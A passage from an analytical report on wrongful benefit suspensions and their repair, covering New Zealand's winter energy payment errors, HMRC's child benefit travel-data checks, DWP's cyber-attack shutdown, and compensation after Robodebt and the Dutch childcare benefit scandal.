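| Payment | Why it stopped | People affected | Arrears per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter Energy Payment | Missing exemption in the Act | 16,270 | Up to $301.06 for a single person, or $468.21 with a dependent child |
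| Main benefits | Backlog | 2,460 | $390 on average, up to nearly $3,000 |
| Supplementary payments | Backlog | 11,990 | $140 on average, up to about $2,800 |

The Otago Daily Times gave the first figure as 16,720, apparently by swapping two digits. Its total of more than 30,000 is a number of payments, not people, because some people, including Evison, lost both a winter payment and a supplementary one.

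Arrears for the two backlog groups came to about $2.5 million, excluding the winter payments. Some people in these groups lost nothing because MSD lifted the suspension before their next payment was due. But the backlog figures may leave out people who missed their deadline because the email alert never arrived.

### Fifteen weeks from the first query

Winter payments began on 28 April 2026. On 30 April, an MSD staff member asked why the system had suspended the payment for people under review. MSD therefore noticed the problem within two days, whereas the unlawful cancellations in Australia took about 17 months to detect.

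Staff, clients and MPs' offices kept asking questions for three months. MSD told them that the system was working as the law intended, an answer the review called "technically correct". Senior leaders learned of the full problem on 13 August.

Each query looked like a problem with one person's case. An official who opened a pensioner's file would see that a review was still incomplete after its due date and that the law required the suspension. The file would not show that the government had meant to exempt the winter payment. Due dates also differ from person to person, so the complaints probably arrived a few at a time. DEWR's outdated business rules had hidden the Australian fault in a similar way.

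MSD could have found this fault from one query, without statistics, because the Act treated every pensioner in the same position the same way. The query only had to reach someone who knew what the policy was supposed to do. Frontline staff usually can't judge whether a result fits the policy's purpose, but they could flag any lawful but odd result, and a policy official could read the flagged cases each week.

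MSD first counted 14,862 pensioners and veterans who lost winter payments between 1 May and 7 August, or about 1,050 a week. If the suspensions were spread evenly, stopping them two weeks into May would have left MSD with about 2,100 people to repay instead of more than 16,000.

MSD also knew little about the suspensions caused by its backlog. In August, an MP asked Prime Minister Christopher Luxon in Parliament whether he was confident that automated decisions and mandatory reviews had not caused main benefits to be wrongly cancelled through delays or errors, and Luxon said yes. The Otago Daily Times reports that Upston answered "No" to a similar question the following week, then said "Possibly" when asked whether the delays had cut any benefits. Days later, MSD confirmed that the delays had cut some benefits.

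Luxon apologised but maintained that his statement had been correct at the time (Crimp, 2026, *Another apology from Luxon after beneficiaries miss out*). MSD had cleared the backlog in mid-August, so most of the suspensions must already have happened when he spoke, and his statement can only have been correct about what he had been told.

At that point, MSD could not say how many people it had wrongly suspended, because the information was in individual client files. To count the people affected in 2026, staff had to go through about 51,000 files one by one. If MSD had kept a log of arriving forms, the computer could have listed every suspension where a form was waiting. The problem may be older than the new law. In May 2025, Dorward (2025) asked MSD in an information request how many people had applied for food grants because their support had stopped even though they had returned their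 forms on time.

### Back pay without compensation

Once senior leaders knew about the winter payments, MSD fixed them quickly. On 13 August it identified between 4,000 and 6,000 people whose payments still needed correcting, according to the Otago Daily Times' *‘Unacceptable’*, and by 15 August it had restarted and backdated them all. Work and Income's *Winter Energy Payment update*, a notice from MSD's benefits service, told people they did not need to do anything. This process was easier for people than the Australian one, which asked some of them for evidence.

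MSD has also repaid everyone it identified as affected by the backlog. It has not paid compensation for missed bills, borrowing or distress, because the review found that the Social Security Act does not authorise it. The Green Party had asked the government to consider compensation before the review came out, in *Greens call for compensation for people wrongfully affected by welfare cuts*. Parliament could change the law to allow compensation, at least for people who can show a cost such as a late fee.

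The review recommended four changes, which MSD says it will carry out:

- amending the Act so that reviews cannot stop pensioners' winter payments
- stronger checks that legislation matches the policy, with sign-off from a senior person outside the policy team
- closer monitoring of complaints and system problems after a change takes effect
- better workload forecasts, which someone independent should challenge

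These changes should make a backlog less likely and a warning easier to notice. But as the press accounts describe them, none would keep a payment going when MSD has not processed a returned form by its due date. MSD has put more staff on the work and expects later rounds to be easier because people's details will be more up to date. By September, however, it had done only about 137,000 of the 330,000 checks it expects to do in a year.

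### What it would cost to pay until the form is read

Once someone has returned their form, MSD could keep paying them by default until a member of staff has read it. This would resemble continued benefits in the United States, except that nobody would have to appeal.

Continuing payments until the forms were processed would have cost nothing extra for people whose payments were wrongly suspended because of the backlog, since MSD paid them the $2.5 million anyway. It would have cost more for people whose forms showed they were entitled to less, because they would have received the old amount for longer.

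MSD's forecast gives a rough idea of that cost. In the impact statement, MSD estimated that reviewing 225,000 extra people would save $238.3 million in benefit spending over five years. Spread evenly, that is about $212 per person a year, or $4 a week. If all 51,000 files that MSD checked by hand had been forms waiting four weeks past their due date, paying everyone in the meantime would have cost about $830,000.

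The true cost could be higher because the average includes people with no change to report, whose forms the computer handles immediately. Even at three times the rate, the cost would be about $2.5 million, roughly what MSD withheld from people who were entitled to it. The state can absorb that loss more easily than someone on a disability benefit can go without $390.

To replace this estimate with a proper one, MSD would need to know:

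- how many returned forms were still waiting on their due dates, and for how long
- how many of them led to a lower payment or none, and how much lower it was
- how much of the overpaid money it could recover, and what recovery would cost in staff time and hardship

The rule could also encourage a few people to send in incomplete forms to keep their payments going. MSD could limit this by requiring answers to the main questions before a form counts as returned.

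Continuing to pay people who never respond would be far more expensive. Someone who no longer qualified could keep the benefit by ignoring every letter, and MSD would lose part of the $238.3 million it expected to save. MSD therefore has a reason to eventually stop paying people who do not reply, but it could first phone them to check that the letter arrived, especially after a fault in its email alerts.

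## United Kingdom: child benefit stopped on travel data, and payments kept going in a system shutdown

In autumn 2025, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, suspended child benefit for 23,794 claimants because travel records appeared to show that they had left the country and not returned. HMRC's default was to stop payments when it had doubts about a family, and about 14,400 of these claimants turned out to be entitled to the benefit. In November 2026, a cyber-attack led the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays most other benefits, to switch off its online services, but its default was to keep paying people who already had a benefit.

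### Matching families to flights

HMRC pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. In 2026–27 the rate is £27.05 a week for the first child and £17.90 for each further child. Claimants generally have to live in the UK, but HMRC may have no contact with a family between a child's birth and 16th birthday, so it can keep paying for years after the family has moved abroad.

The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), a report by the UK's public spending watchdog, sets out how HMRC looked for these families in 2025:

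1. HMRC gave the Home Office, the interior ministry, the names, dates of birth, addresses and National Insurance numbers of claimants.
2. The Home Office compared them with airline passenger records and returned the claimants who appeared to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks.
3. HMRC removed some cases, such as people who had died or who worked abroad for the government.
4. Staff opened an enquiry into each remaining case they reached, suspended the payment at once and wrote to the claimant, who had a month to prove that they lived in the UK.
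5. HMRC restored the payment if it accepted the proof. Otherwise it ended the claim, including when the claimant did not reply.

Airlines submit these records before departure, so they include passengers who never boarded. The UK does not collect border data on people leaving, and the Home Office could not use its arrivals data for this match. A family could therefore appear to have emigrated if it missed its flight, or if it flew out and came home by ferry or through the Channel Tunnel. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* reports that one family did not fly because their child had a seizure at the departure gate.

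The airline data was a particular problem in Northern Ireland because people can fly out of the UK from there, return through the Republic of Ireland and cross the land border, so their return does not appear in the data. HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026), told Parliament's Treasury Committee in a letter that HMRC had opened enquiries into 826 people in Northern Ireland and found 744 of them eligible. That is 90%, compared with about 60% in the rest of the UK.

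Many families also had trouble proving where they lived. HMRC asked for bank statements, letters from a school and a doctor, and return tickets, which someone who had never left could not supply. It sent people who had travelled to the European Economic Area an untested 14-page form with 73 questions. HMRC believes most of the claimants received this version of the form.

### What the pilot had checked

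HMRC had tested the match in 2024 on a random sample of 200,000 claimants. Before contacting anyone, experienced staff checked the Pay As You Earn (PAYE) system, through which employers deduct income tax, for signs that claimants were still employed in the UK. This check removed 527 of 4,183 matches, or 13%, and those families kept their payments without hearing from HMRC.

In the full rollout, HMRC moved the check to the end of the enquiry, when the payment had already stopped. It had planned to use experienced staff from another benefit, but they were not available in time, and it judged the check too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them. Operational staff, analysts and policy officials made the change at a workshop in May 2025. No senior official was responsible for the whole project. Dunton (2025) reported in *HMRC dubbed ‘cavalier’ over Child Benefit fraud crackdown*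 that Marks described the change as streamlining and that Meg Hillier, the Treasury Committee's chair, called the rollout "cavalier".

In the rollout, the Home Office also searched the previous five years of travel, instead of the previous 12 months as in the pilot. Nobody had planned this change, and HMRC did not notice it until the rollout was under way, because the share of claimants matched was about the same as before. The longer period made the match more likely to pick up a trip abroad that ended before the child was born.

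UK law requires a pilot before departments share data in this way, and a cross-government board reviewed the results. But the board's job was to oversee data sharing, and HMRC did not tell it that the checks on the data were about to change. The board therefore recommended the rollout based on results from a pilot that used different checks.

The missing PAYE check explains only part of what went wrong. HMRC later ran a simpler version of the check on the suspended cases, and 5,327 people passed. They would have kept their payments if HMRC had run it before suspending them, but about 9,000 other eligible families would still have lost theirs. For example, the check could miss self-employed people because PAYE does not cover them.

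Even in the pilot, 1,411 of the 3,656 people whose payments were suspended (39%) were eligible. HMRC concluded from the other 61% that it was right to suspend payments immediately. Its assessment of the effects on claimants had predicted a "small additional administrational burden" for fewer than 1% of all recipients. This was accurate, since 23,794 of the 6.9 million recipients were affected, or about 0.3%, but it did not show how many of the people losing their money were entitled to it.

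HMRC told the National Audit Office that it did not use automated decision-making, because staff suspended each payment by hand. Staff could allow for some circumstances, such as a request for more time. But the procedure was to suspend every payment as soon as an enquiry opened, so their involvement was a weak safeguard against a false match.

### Ten weeks to notice, two weeks to pause

HMRC opened a few hundred enquiries a week in August and early September, then quickly increased the number. The National Audit Office compared the number of new enquiries with the number of calls from the people affected.

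| Week beginning, 2025 | New enquiries | Calls as a share of open enquiries |
|---|---|---|
| 11 August | 312 | 10% |
| 8 September | 268 | 8% |
| 15 September | 1,438 | 4% |
| 29 September | 3,607 | 13% |
| 13 October | 4,599 | 13% |
| 20 October | 5,240 | 13% |
| 27 October | 743 | 16% |

*Child Benefit* (Tomlinson, 2026), a Treasury minister's answer to an MP, confirmed that HMRC realised in mid-October that it was catching people who should not have been in the exercise. HMRC stopped opening new enquiries at the end of the month. The detection delay was therefore about ten weeks and the pause delay about two. HMRC paused far more quickly than the Australian department, which took ten months after its lawyers' warning. Even so, HMRC opened 5,240 enquiries in the week of 20 October, more than in any other week. At the final eligibility rate, about 3,200 of those people were entitled to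 their money.

HMRC had expected more calls as it opened more enquiries, so the rise in calls did not stand out at first. It also looked at total complaints about child benefit, which did not increase. But HMRC had suspended payments to only about one family in 290, so even a large rise in complaints from those families might not noticeably change the total.

If HMRC had stopped opening new enquiries when the call rate reached 12%, it would have stopped around the start of October and spared about 14,000 people a suspension. But that threshold is easy to choose in hindsight, and some calls came from people who were not entitled. Checking a sample of suspended cases would have been more reliable, and mistakes were so common that a small sample would have been enough. If HMRC had run the simple PAYE check on 100 suspended cases in August, it would probably have cleared about 22 of them.

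HMRC also expanded its enquiries before it knew the results of the early cases. By the end of the week of 8 September, it had opened about 2,000 enquiries and, judging by the number still active, closed only about 240. The following week, it opened more than five times as many as in the week of 8 September. If HMRC had waited another month, it could have seen how the August cases ended, but it would have made some further payments to people who had moved abroad.

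The pause still prevented a lot of harm. HMRC held back more than 14,000 matches that it had not yet started on, saving them for a later rollout. If they resembled the earlier ones, more than 8,000 of the people matched were eligible.

### Restoring the payments

From the end of October, HMRC reviewed the cases of families whose payments it had already stopped. It trained the temporary staff to do the simplified PAYE check. By mid-November, it had automatically restored payments, with arrears, to the 5,327 people who passed. They did not have to send evidence, unlike many of the Australians whose benefits the authorities had unlawfully cancelled.

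Other people could now confirm by phone, without documents, that they lived in the UK, and HMRC gave everyone four more weeks to reply. The National Audit Office thought this probably made the check easier to pass. HMRC may therefore have restored some payments to families who had left the UK, in exchange for ending wrongful denials sooner.

HMRC could not say how long, on average, eligible families went without their money. It had settled 93% of their cases by the end of December, when about 1,000 families were still waiting. A family with two children that lost its payments from mid-September to mid-November would have missed around £400.

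By April 2026, HMRC had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, or about £63 each. When the auditors asked about claimants' experience, HMRC pointed to this low figure and the small number of complaints. But people had to ask for compensation and show a financial loss or distress, and many may not have thought the cost of an overdraft or a late bill worth claiming.

### Why the share of mistakes kept changing

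In January 2026, HMRC gave Parliament figures showing that most of the people whose Child Benefit it had frozen were eligible for it. Of 23,794 cases, HMRC had found 17,048 people eligible and just over 1,100 ineligible, with about 5,600 cases still open, according to Civil Service World's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error*. Eligible people made up about 72% of all cases and 94% of those HMRC had resolved.

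These figures were wrong. In March, HMRC told MPs that it had found recording errors, according to Beyond the Vote's summary of HMRC's letter, *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026). The figures included some cases that HMRC had assessed but never opened as enquiries. Marks later provided a corrected series, which the table compares with the first report.

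| Figures | Eligible | Ineligible | Open | Eligible share of resolved cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First report, January 2026 | 17,048 | just over 1,100 | about 5,600 | 94% |
| Corrected, December 2025 | 12,800 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 92% |
| Corrected, January 2026 | 13,100 | 5,000 | 5,700 | 73% |
| Corrected, February 2026 | 13,700 | 9,600 | 500 | 59% |
| Latest, 27 July 2026 | 14,400 | 9,300 | 100 | 61% |

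Apart from the recording errors, the first figures were misleading because eligible cases tended to be resolved sooner. In the corrected series, 92% of the resolved cases in December were eligible. Eligible people had a strong reason to answer quickly, and many passed the PAYE check without having to answer. People who had moved abroad had less reason to reply, and HMRC closed most of their cases only in January and February. The resolved cases in December therefore greatly overstated the error rate. Eligible people made up 54% of all cases at that point, including open ones, which was much closer to the final result.

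HMRC ended the claims of people who did not reply, and its final figures count them as ineligible without separating them from people it showed to be living abroad. More than 8,000 of the ineligible decisions came after December. If one in ten of those people lived in the UK but had missed the letters or given up on the forms, over 800 eligible families would be wrongly counted as ineligible. Some people objected, and the number counted as ineligible fell by about 300 between March and July as HMRC reconsidered cases.

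Counts of the families harmed also differ. The National Audit Office's press release *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud* gives the number of eligible people suspended as "over 8000". This excludes the 5,327 whose payments HMRC restored after the PAYE check, although they had lost their money too.

### What the exercise saved

HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved about £60 million, less than half of the £128 million it had expected for the year. The estimate is based on about 9,500 ineligible claims, or about £6,300 each. A family with two children receives about £2,300 a year, so the estimate presumably includes several years of payments that HMRC thinks it would otherwise have made, and depends on how long those families would have kept claiming.

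Before the rollout, HMRC predicted savings of £366 million over five years and a return of about £14 for every £1 spent. In November 2025, it still expected about £350 million, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC to the Chair of Treasury Committee* (2025). By September 2026, Marks expected less than that. He proposed to make up some of the difference by searching travel data over a longer period, and promised safeguards to stop HMRC investigating absences from before a family's claim began.

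Very little of the saving depended on stopping payments immediately. If all 9,300 ineligible families had two children, paying them for one more month while HMRC waited for an answer would have cost about £1.8 million, or 3% of the £60 million saving. HMRC might have recovered part of that, although this is difficult when people are abroad. A letter warning that payments will stop in a month gives people much the same reason to reply as a suspension does, without taking money from those entitled to it.

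### Asking before the payment stops

In November 2025, HMRC promised to give families at least a month to respond before suspending their payments. It had already tried this with about 370 enquiries at the end of October, and it applied the rule to all new cases when it restarted the exercise in March 2026. If someone does not answer in the first month, HMRC suspends their payment and gives them another month to send evidence before it decides whether to end the claim.

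HMRC also put the PAYE check back at the start and added ferry and Channel Tunnel records to the data matching. It excluded people from Northern Ireland who had left through the Republic, and cases where the child was born after the trip. The first form now has at most 18 questions. People can still lose their payment by default, but only after a letter goes unanswered.

At first, HMRC opened 50 enquiries a week and had a separate team check every case. From the second half of April, it opened about 100 a week. By 27 July, it had opened almost 4,100 and closed about 650, so it had again expanded before it knew how most cases would end. Expanding early is less risky than it was in 2025, because an eligible family that answers on time keeps its payments. Almost half of the closed cases involved ineligible claimants, up from 39% in the first rollout. If such cases again take longer to resolve,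 the final share will be higher.

DWP had earlier retreated from automatically suspending Universal Credit claims. Universal Credit is the main benefit for working-age people on low incomes and can include help with rent, so losing it puts a family in more immediate trouble than losing child benefit alone. Both departments have moved towards asking claimants before stopping payments, but HMRC did so only after its suspensions had gone wrong. HMRC has now shared its experience with DWP, which is considering using the same travel data and has tried a model for selecting claims to review.

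### Keeping payments going during a shutdown

DWP detected an attempt to break into its systems on Thursday 26 November 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Welfare and Pension Services Taken Offline Following Cyber Incident* cites a journalist's report that the department took down all its online services at about nine that evening. The magazine quotes Trevor Dearing of the security company Illumio as arguing that shutting systems down is the only safe option when nobody can be sure how far an attacker has got.

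The automation had not made any wrong decisions, so DWP had no reason to doubt anyone's entitlement. It kept making its regular payments, around 2.5 million a day worth some £1.3 billion, according to LBC's *Universal Credit system back online after cyber attack*. The Work and Pensions Secretary, Pat McFadden, said DWP clears payments several days in advance. Friday's payments were therefore presumably on their way before the services went down.

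DWP fell back on telephone lines and Jobcentres, its local offices, for everything people normally did online. Its statement of 2 December sets out what different groups could expect.

| Person's situation | What DWP promised | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving a regular benefit or pension | Payment as normal | The amount could be out of date |
| Missed an appointment or could not report a change because of the attack | No sanction | DWP had to accept that the attack was the reason |
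| Already sanctioned before the attack | Nothing new | The sanction still applied |
| Self-employed, with earnings to report | Reporting by phone or at a Jobcentre | Missing the deadline could affect the payment |
| Making a new claim | Backdating "where appropriate", and help by phone if urgent | No money until DWP processed the claim |

Continuing existing payments was close to a safe state for people already receiving a benefit, but the amount could be out of date. Someone who lost their job during the shutdown would have received too little until DWP recorded the change. DWP also promised to contact claimants who had missed a reporting deadline and collect their details so that it could keep paying them. That made DWP responsible for getting in touch, whereas in 2025 HMRC stopped the payments and left families to make contact.

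The promise on sanctions covered only problems that the attack had caused. IBTimes UK's *DWP Promises Funds Will Be 'Paid as Normal' After Cyber Attack* describes Jacob Dwight, a 21-year-old who feared losing a quarter of his income after he could not log in to explain why he had missed a meeting. If he had missed it for a reason unrelated to the attack, it is unclear whether the promise covered the missed meeting or only his delay in explaining it. A general pause on new sanctions would have avoided such disputes, but DWP did not announce one.

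The same report describes a student carer who borrowed from friends when his Carer's Allowance did not arrive. DWP saw no sign that the attack had delayed regular payments, and nobody has independently established why his payment was missing. With 2.5 million payments a day, some go wrong every week, but during a shutdown people with ordinary payment problems have to compete with everyone else for the same phone lines.

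New claimants had the least protection. DWP asked people with non-urgent claims to wait for the website, and its helplines kept their usual hours, so they were closed over the first weekend. LBC reported that DWP would backdate any delayed claim, but DWP itself said it would do so "where appropriate", which left it room to refuse. People who assumed they had to wait for the site to return, and kept no record of when they first tried to claim, might have struggled to show when their claim should start.

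Universal Credit came back online on 2 December. LBC's *State pensions and child maintenance back online after cyber attack on DWP* reported that by 4 December the state pension and child maintenance services had returned and people could apply for pension credit, a top-up for poorer pensioners. DWP warned that access could still be intermittent and that other services would take longer to return.

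Neither DWP's statement nor the LBC reports give a figure for the backlog, but reopening the website probably did not clear it at once. On 2 December, new Universal Credit claimants still could not verify their identity online and had to phone or visit a Jobcentre, so the website could accept their claims faster than staff could complete them.

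## Undoing years of decisions: Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefit scandal

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government's Robodebt scheme used an unlawful calculation to demand money back from people who had received benefits. The government claimed at least A$1.763 billion this way from about 433,000 people, according to *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the Federal Court judgment that approved the latest compensation. In the Netherlands, the tax authority made tens of thousands of parents repay childcare benefit, often over small gaps in their paperwork. Both governments continued these practices for years after the first warnings, and both are still compensating people. Australia expects to make its last payments in 2028, and the Dutch government aims to finish at the end of 2027.

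### How averaging produced false debts

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. The Department of Human Services, which ran Robodebt, took a person's income from tax office records, divided it evenly over a period and compared the result with what the person had reported. The period was often whatever dates of employment the employer had given, according to the Royal Commission's report, as quoted by the legal blog barnoldlaw (2023).

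Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in a job from July to December, loses it, and claims a benefit from January to June. She correctly reports that she has no income. Her employer's tax record covers the whole financial year, which in Australia runs from July to June. The benefit in this example pays A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$100.

| Per fortnight | July to December | January to June |
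|---|---|---|
| What she earned | A$2,000 | Nothing |
| What averaging assumes she earned | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | None | A$600 |
| Benefit due on the averaged income | No claim | A$150 |

Income averaging makes it look as if a welfare recipient who owes nothing was overpaid A$450 in each of 13 fortnights, so the department claims A$5,850 from her.

The annual figure in her tax record was correct, so checking it again with the tax office would not have revealed the mistake. She had to disprove the debt herself, for instance with payslips, and if she could not explain the discrepancy, the department treated the debt as real. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, notes that the scheme went back to the 2010–11 financial year. Some people therefore needed payslips that were five or more years old.

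In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law, because the law required officials to look at actual fortnightly income. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 did not mention averaging and falsely claimed that the way of assessing income would not change. The government expected the package containing Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

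Once the scheme was running, an appeals tribunal repeatedly rejected averaging as proof of a debt. The Royal Commission, as quoted by Beach, concluded that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality were apparent by the beginning of 2017, and that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised it then. The first warning came before the first wrong decision, so detection was not the problem. The pause delay, counted only from the scheme's launch, was more than four years.

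### From the 2019 halt to the 2026 settlement

In November 2019, the government announced that it would no longer raise debts solely on the basis of averaged income, but this did not cancel existing debts. The same month, in a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato, it conceded that it had no legal basis for her debt. According to the report summary of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the government decided in 2020 to reduce to zero every debt it had raised wholly or partly through averaging.

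By then the department had recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 people, or nearly A$2,000 each on average. It had taken the money from later benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts. Repaying it was the simplest part of undoing the decisions, because the department had records of how much it had taken from each person.

In 2020, the government also agreed to settle a class action. The New Daily (2023) put the settlement at A$1.2 billion, but most of this must have been refunds and cancelled debts, since compensation was only about A$112 million. That is an average of less than A$300 for each of the 381,000 people who had paid. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* records that the government distributed the money in 2022. But in October 2022, almost 200,000 people were still waiting for the government to drop debts that they had spent years disputing.

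The Royal Commission, which sat from August 2022 to July 2023, published thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had not seen when they settled. Two members of the class action, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, used them to try to reopen the case. They argued that certain officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was, which can amount to misfeasance in public office, a civil wrong. The government agreed to a new settlement in 2025, and Beach approved it on 23 June 2026 without ruling on whether the officials had committed misfeasance.

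The government will pay up to A$548.5 million on top of the first A$112 million:

- A$475 million in compensation, of which A$35 million goes to the company that helped fund the litigation
- up to A$60 million for assessing claims and paying people
- up to A$13.5 million in legal costs

About 125,000 people had registered by June 2026, according to Garbutt-Young's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*. An equal split of the remaining compensation would give each person about A$3,500, though actual payments will vary widely. The government is changing the law so that a payment does not reduce someone's current benefit. The first payments should go out before the end of 2026, according to the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*.

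Counts of those affected differ, partly because some people received a demand for information but never a debt based on averaged income. The government has spoken of more than 500,000 victims, for instance in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, compared with 433,000 in the judgment. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, well above the A$1.7 billion the original package was supposed to save.

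### How Dutch parents came to owe whole years of benefit

Dutch childcare benefit covers part of a family's childcare costs, and the parents pay the rest. The tax authority pays the benefit in advance and checks it later. If parents could not prove that they had paid their full share, the authority reclaimed the benefit for the entire year.

Suppose a mother's childcare costs €12,000 and the benefit covers €10,000. She should pay the other €2,000 but can prove she paid only €1,500. Under the all-or-nothing rule the authority used, she would have to repay the full €10,000. If the rule were proportional, the authority would recognise costs of €11,500 and reclaim about €417. The Netherlands' highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing rule for years and changed its position only in October 2019.

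The authority used a computer model to give applications a risk score, and staff examined those with the highest scores. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, which the country's data protection authority later found discriminatory. IamExpat's *Over 4.000 childcare benefit scandal victims still await Dutch aid* reports that dual nationality and foreign origin also served as signs of possible fraud.

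A model that only selects cases for checking can cause unequal harm even if staff apply the rules to everyone in the same way. Suppose the authority checks 10% of Dutch parents and 20% of other parents, and finds gaps in the paperwork of a quarter of the parents it checks in each group. It then reclaims a year's benefit from 2.5% of the Dutch parents and 5% of the others, although both groups keep equally good records. Without the all-or-nothing rule, most of these parents would lose a few hundred euros at most.

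The model was only one cause. The authority also investigated childminding agencies it suspected of fraud and stopped the benefits of parents who used them, often without evidence against the parents themselves. If it decided that a parent had acted with intent or gross negligence, it refused them an affordable repayment plan. In March 2017, Sandra Palmen, then a lawyer at the authority and now the state secretary in charge of the recovery operation, wrote an internal memo advising that the authority had acted wrongly in one of these investigations and should compensate the parents. Her superiors did not follow the advice.

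### The Dutch recovery operation

The recovery operation began in 2020 and goes through up to four stages:

1. Parents had to register by the end of 2023, with exceptions for those who had a good reason to be late. About 69,600 did.
2. Officials made a quick first check. Parents who passed it received €30,000, as Ergin and Palmen (2025), in *Vragen van het lid Ergin (DENK) aan de Staatssecretaris van Financiën*, confirm.
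3. A caseworker then went through each year in detail and asked the parent for their own account. This could increase the payment or reverse a refusal.
4. Parents whose losses were greater than this could claim additional damages.

*Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (Palmen, 2026) sets out the formula for the third stage. A parent gets back the benefit they lost, plus 25% of that amount for material damage and €500 for every six months the problems lasted. If the authority wrongly reclaimed €10,000 and the problems lasted six years, the formula would give €10,000 + €2,500 + €6,000, or €18,500. The parent would receive €30,000, because that is the minimum payment.

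By the end of 2025, officials had recognised 43,753 parents as victims and finished almost all the detailed assessments. The average award was about €40,400, and roughly 60% of the parents received no more than the minimum.

Parents also received debt relief, because creditors could otherwise have taken the compensation. Public bodies cancelled €1.06 billion of parents' debts. A separate office paid off private debts for 15,502 parents, at an average of €13,921, and refunded 1,352 parents who had already paid such debts. According to Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a set of ministerial answers to the Dutch parliament, 242 parents also used an emergency procedure to prevent eviction or seizure of their property or income.

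The Dutch government's operation to compensate parents had cost about €6.9 billion by the end of 2025, or nearly €158,000 for each recognised parent. Only about €1.7 billion of this went on the €30,000 payments and the awards from detailed assessments. The rest covered costs such as debts, payments to children and former partners, and staff. The operation had the equivalent of 2,320 full-time staff at the start of 2025. The government has budgeted more than €11 billion in total.

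Despite this spending, the recovery agency has often been late. Courts ordered it 17,937 times to decide a case by a set date, and it missed the date 14,083 times. At the end of 2025, it had 8,703 undecided objections. Of the objections it had formally decided, it upheld 37% at least in part.

The fourth stage is now the slowest. Almost 20,000 parents had applied for additional damages by March 2026, and the agency had settled 3,300 cases. Parents can use a digital service or a foundation that interviews each of them. IamExpat reports that about 80% chose the foundation, where a case takes around 180 days, compared with 45 through the digital service. Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026) reported in September that the foundation was completing about 300 cases a month and needed to complete at least 675 a month to finish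 by the end of 2027.

### Flat payments or individual assessment

Both countries combined flat payments with individual assessment. Australians with a valid claim can choose between the two, except for bereaved relatives, who need an assessment. People who paid more than they owed can accept A$1,750 without sending evidence. Those who paid nothing, or who turned out to owe at least as much as they had paid, can get A$1,000 if they show that the debt caused them some loss. Anyone who wants more must submit a claim with evidence. The Dutch government paid its much larger flat sum first and assessed the parents afterwards.

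| | Flat payment | Individual assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Australia expects to finish by February 2027. The Dutch first checks took until the end of 2024. | Australia expects to finish by July 2028. The Dutch assessments took until the end of 2025, and additional damages will take at least two more years. |
| Accuracy | People with small losses get too much and people with large losses too little. | The payment can match the loss, if evidence of it survives. |
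| Cost | Little work per case, but a high flat sum makes mistakes about who qualifies expensive. | A lot of work per case, and more objections and lawsuits. |
| Burden of proof | Light or none, if the agency's own records show who qualifies. | Falls largely on the claimant, unless the agency accepts their account. |

The Dutch flat payment was slow for a flat payment because officials first had to decide who was a victim, and with €30,000 at stake, they had to decide carefully. Even so, the first check wrongly rejected 14,805 parents whom the detailed assessment later recognised as victims, about a third of all recognised parents.

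There may have been even more mistakes in the other direction. *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (NL Times, June 2026) summarised an investigation by the newspaper NRC, based on internal documents and accounts from seven people closely involved. These people believed that at least 20,000 parents had received compensation although they were not really victims, but their figure did not come from a recount of the files. At €30,000 each, that would be at least €600 million. If they are right, some of the 14,805 parents may have been correctly rejected the first time, and the first check may have been more accurate than it looks.

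According to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026), senior officials and ministers ignored internal warnings that parents were wrongly receiving compensation, and help for the real victims took longer as a result. The ministry will not ask for the money back. That seems right, because demanding repayment again would repeat the original harm for any parent whom officials wrongly removed from the list of victims.

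€600 million also looks smaller next to the cost of assessing people. The government has set aside almost €1.1 billion, about a quarter of its €4.3 billion budget from 2026 onwards, for running the remaining schemes. Some wrongful payments are acceptable for the sake of speed, but a lower flat sum would have made each one cheaper and reduced the gap between a parent who just qualified and one who just missed out.

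Australia's lower payments avoid this problem, but more people have to prove larger losses. One objector to the settlement pointed out that many victims had been too poor to see a doctor at the time, so they have no medical records to support a claim. The usual argument for requiring proof, that weak claims use up money meant for stronger ones, has less force here because the fund will probably be large enough to pay individual claims almost in full, and any money left over goes back to the government.

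Parents need less proof when they claim through the Dutch foundation or the digital service. Blik op Nieuws' *Vergoeden aanvullende schade gedupeerde ouders gaat sneller* reports that both start from the parent's own account and require supporting documents on only a few points. The foundation's settlements have averaged more than €76,000, so even large claims do not always require full proof.

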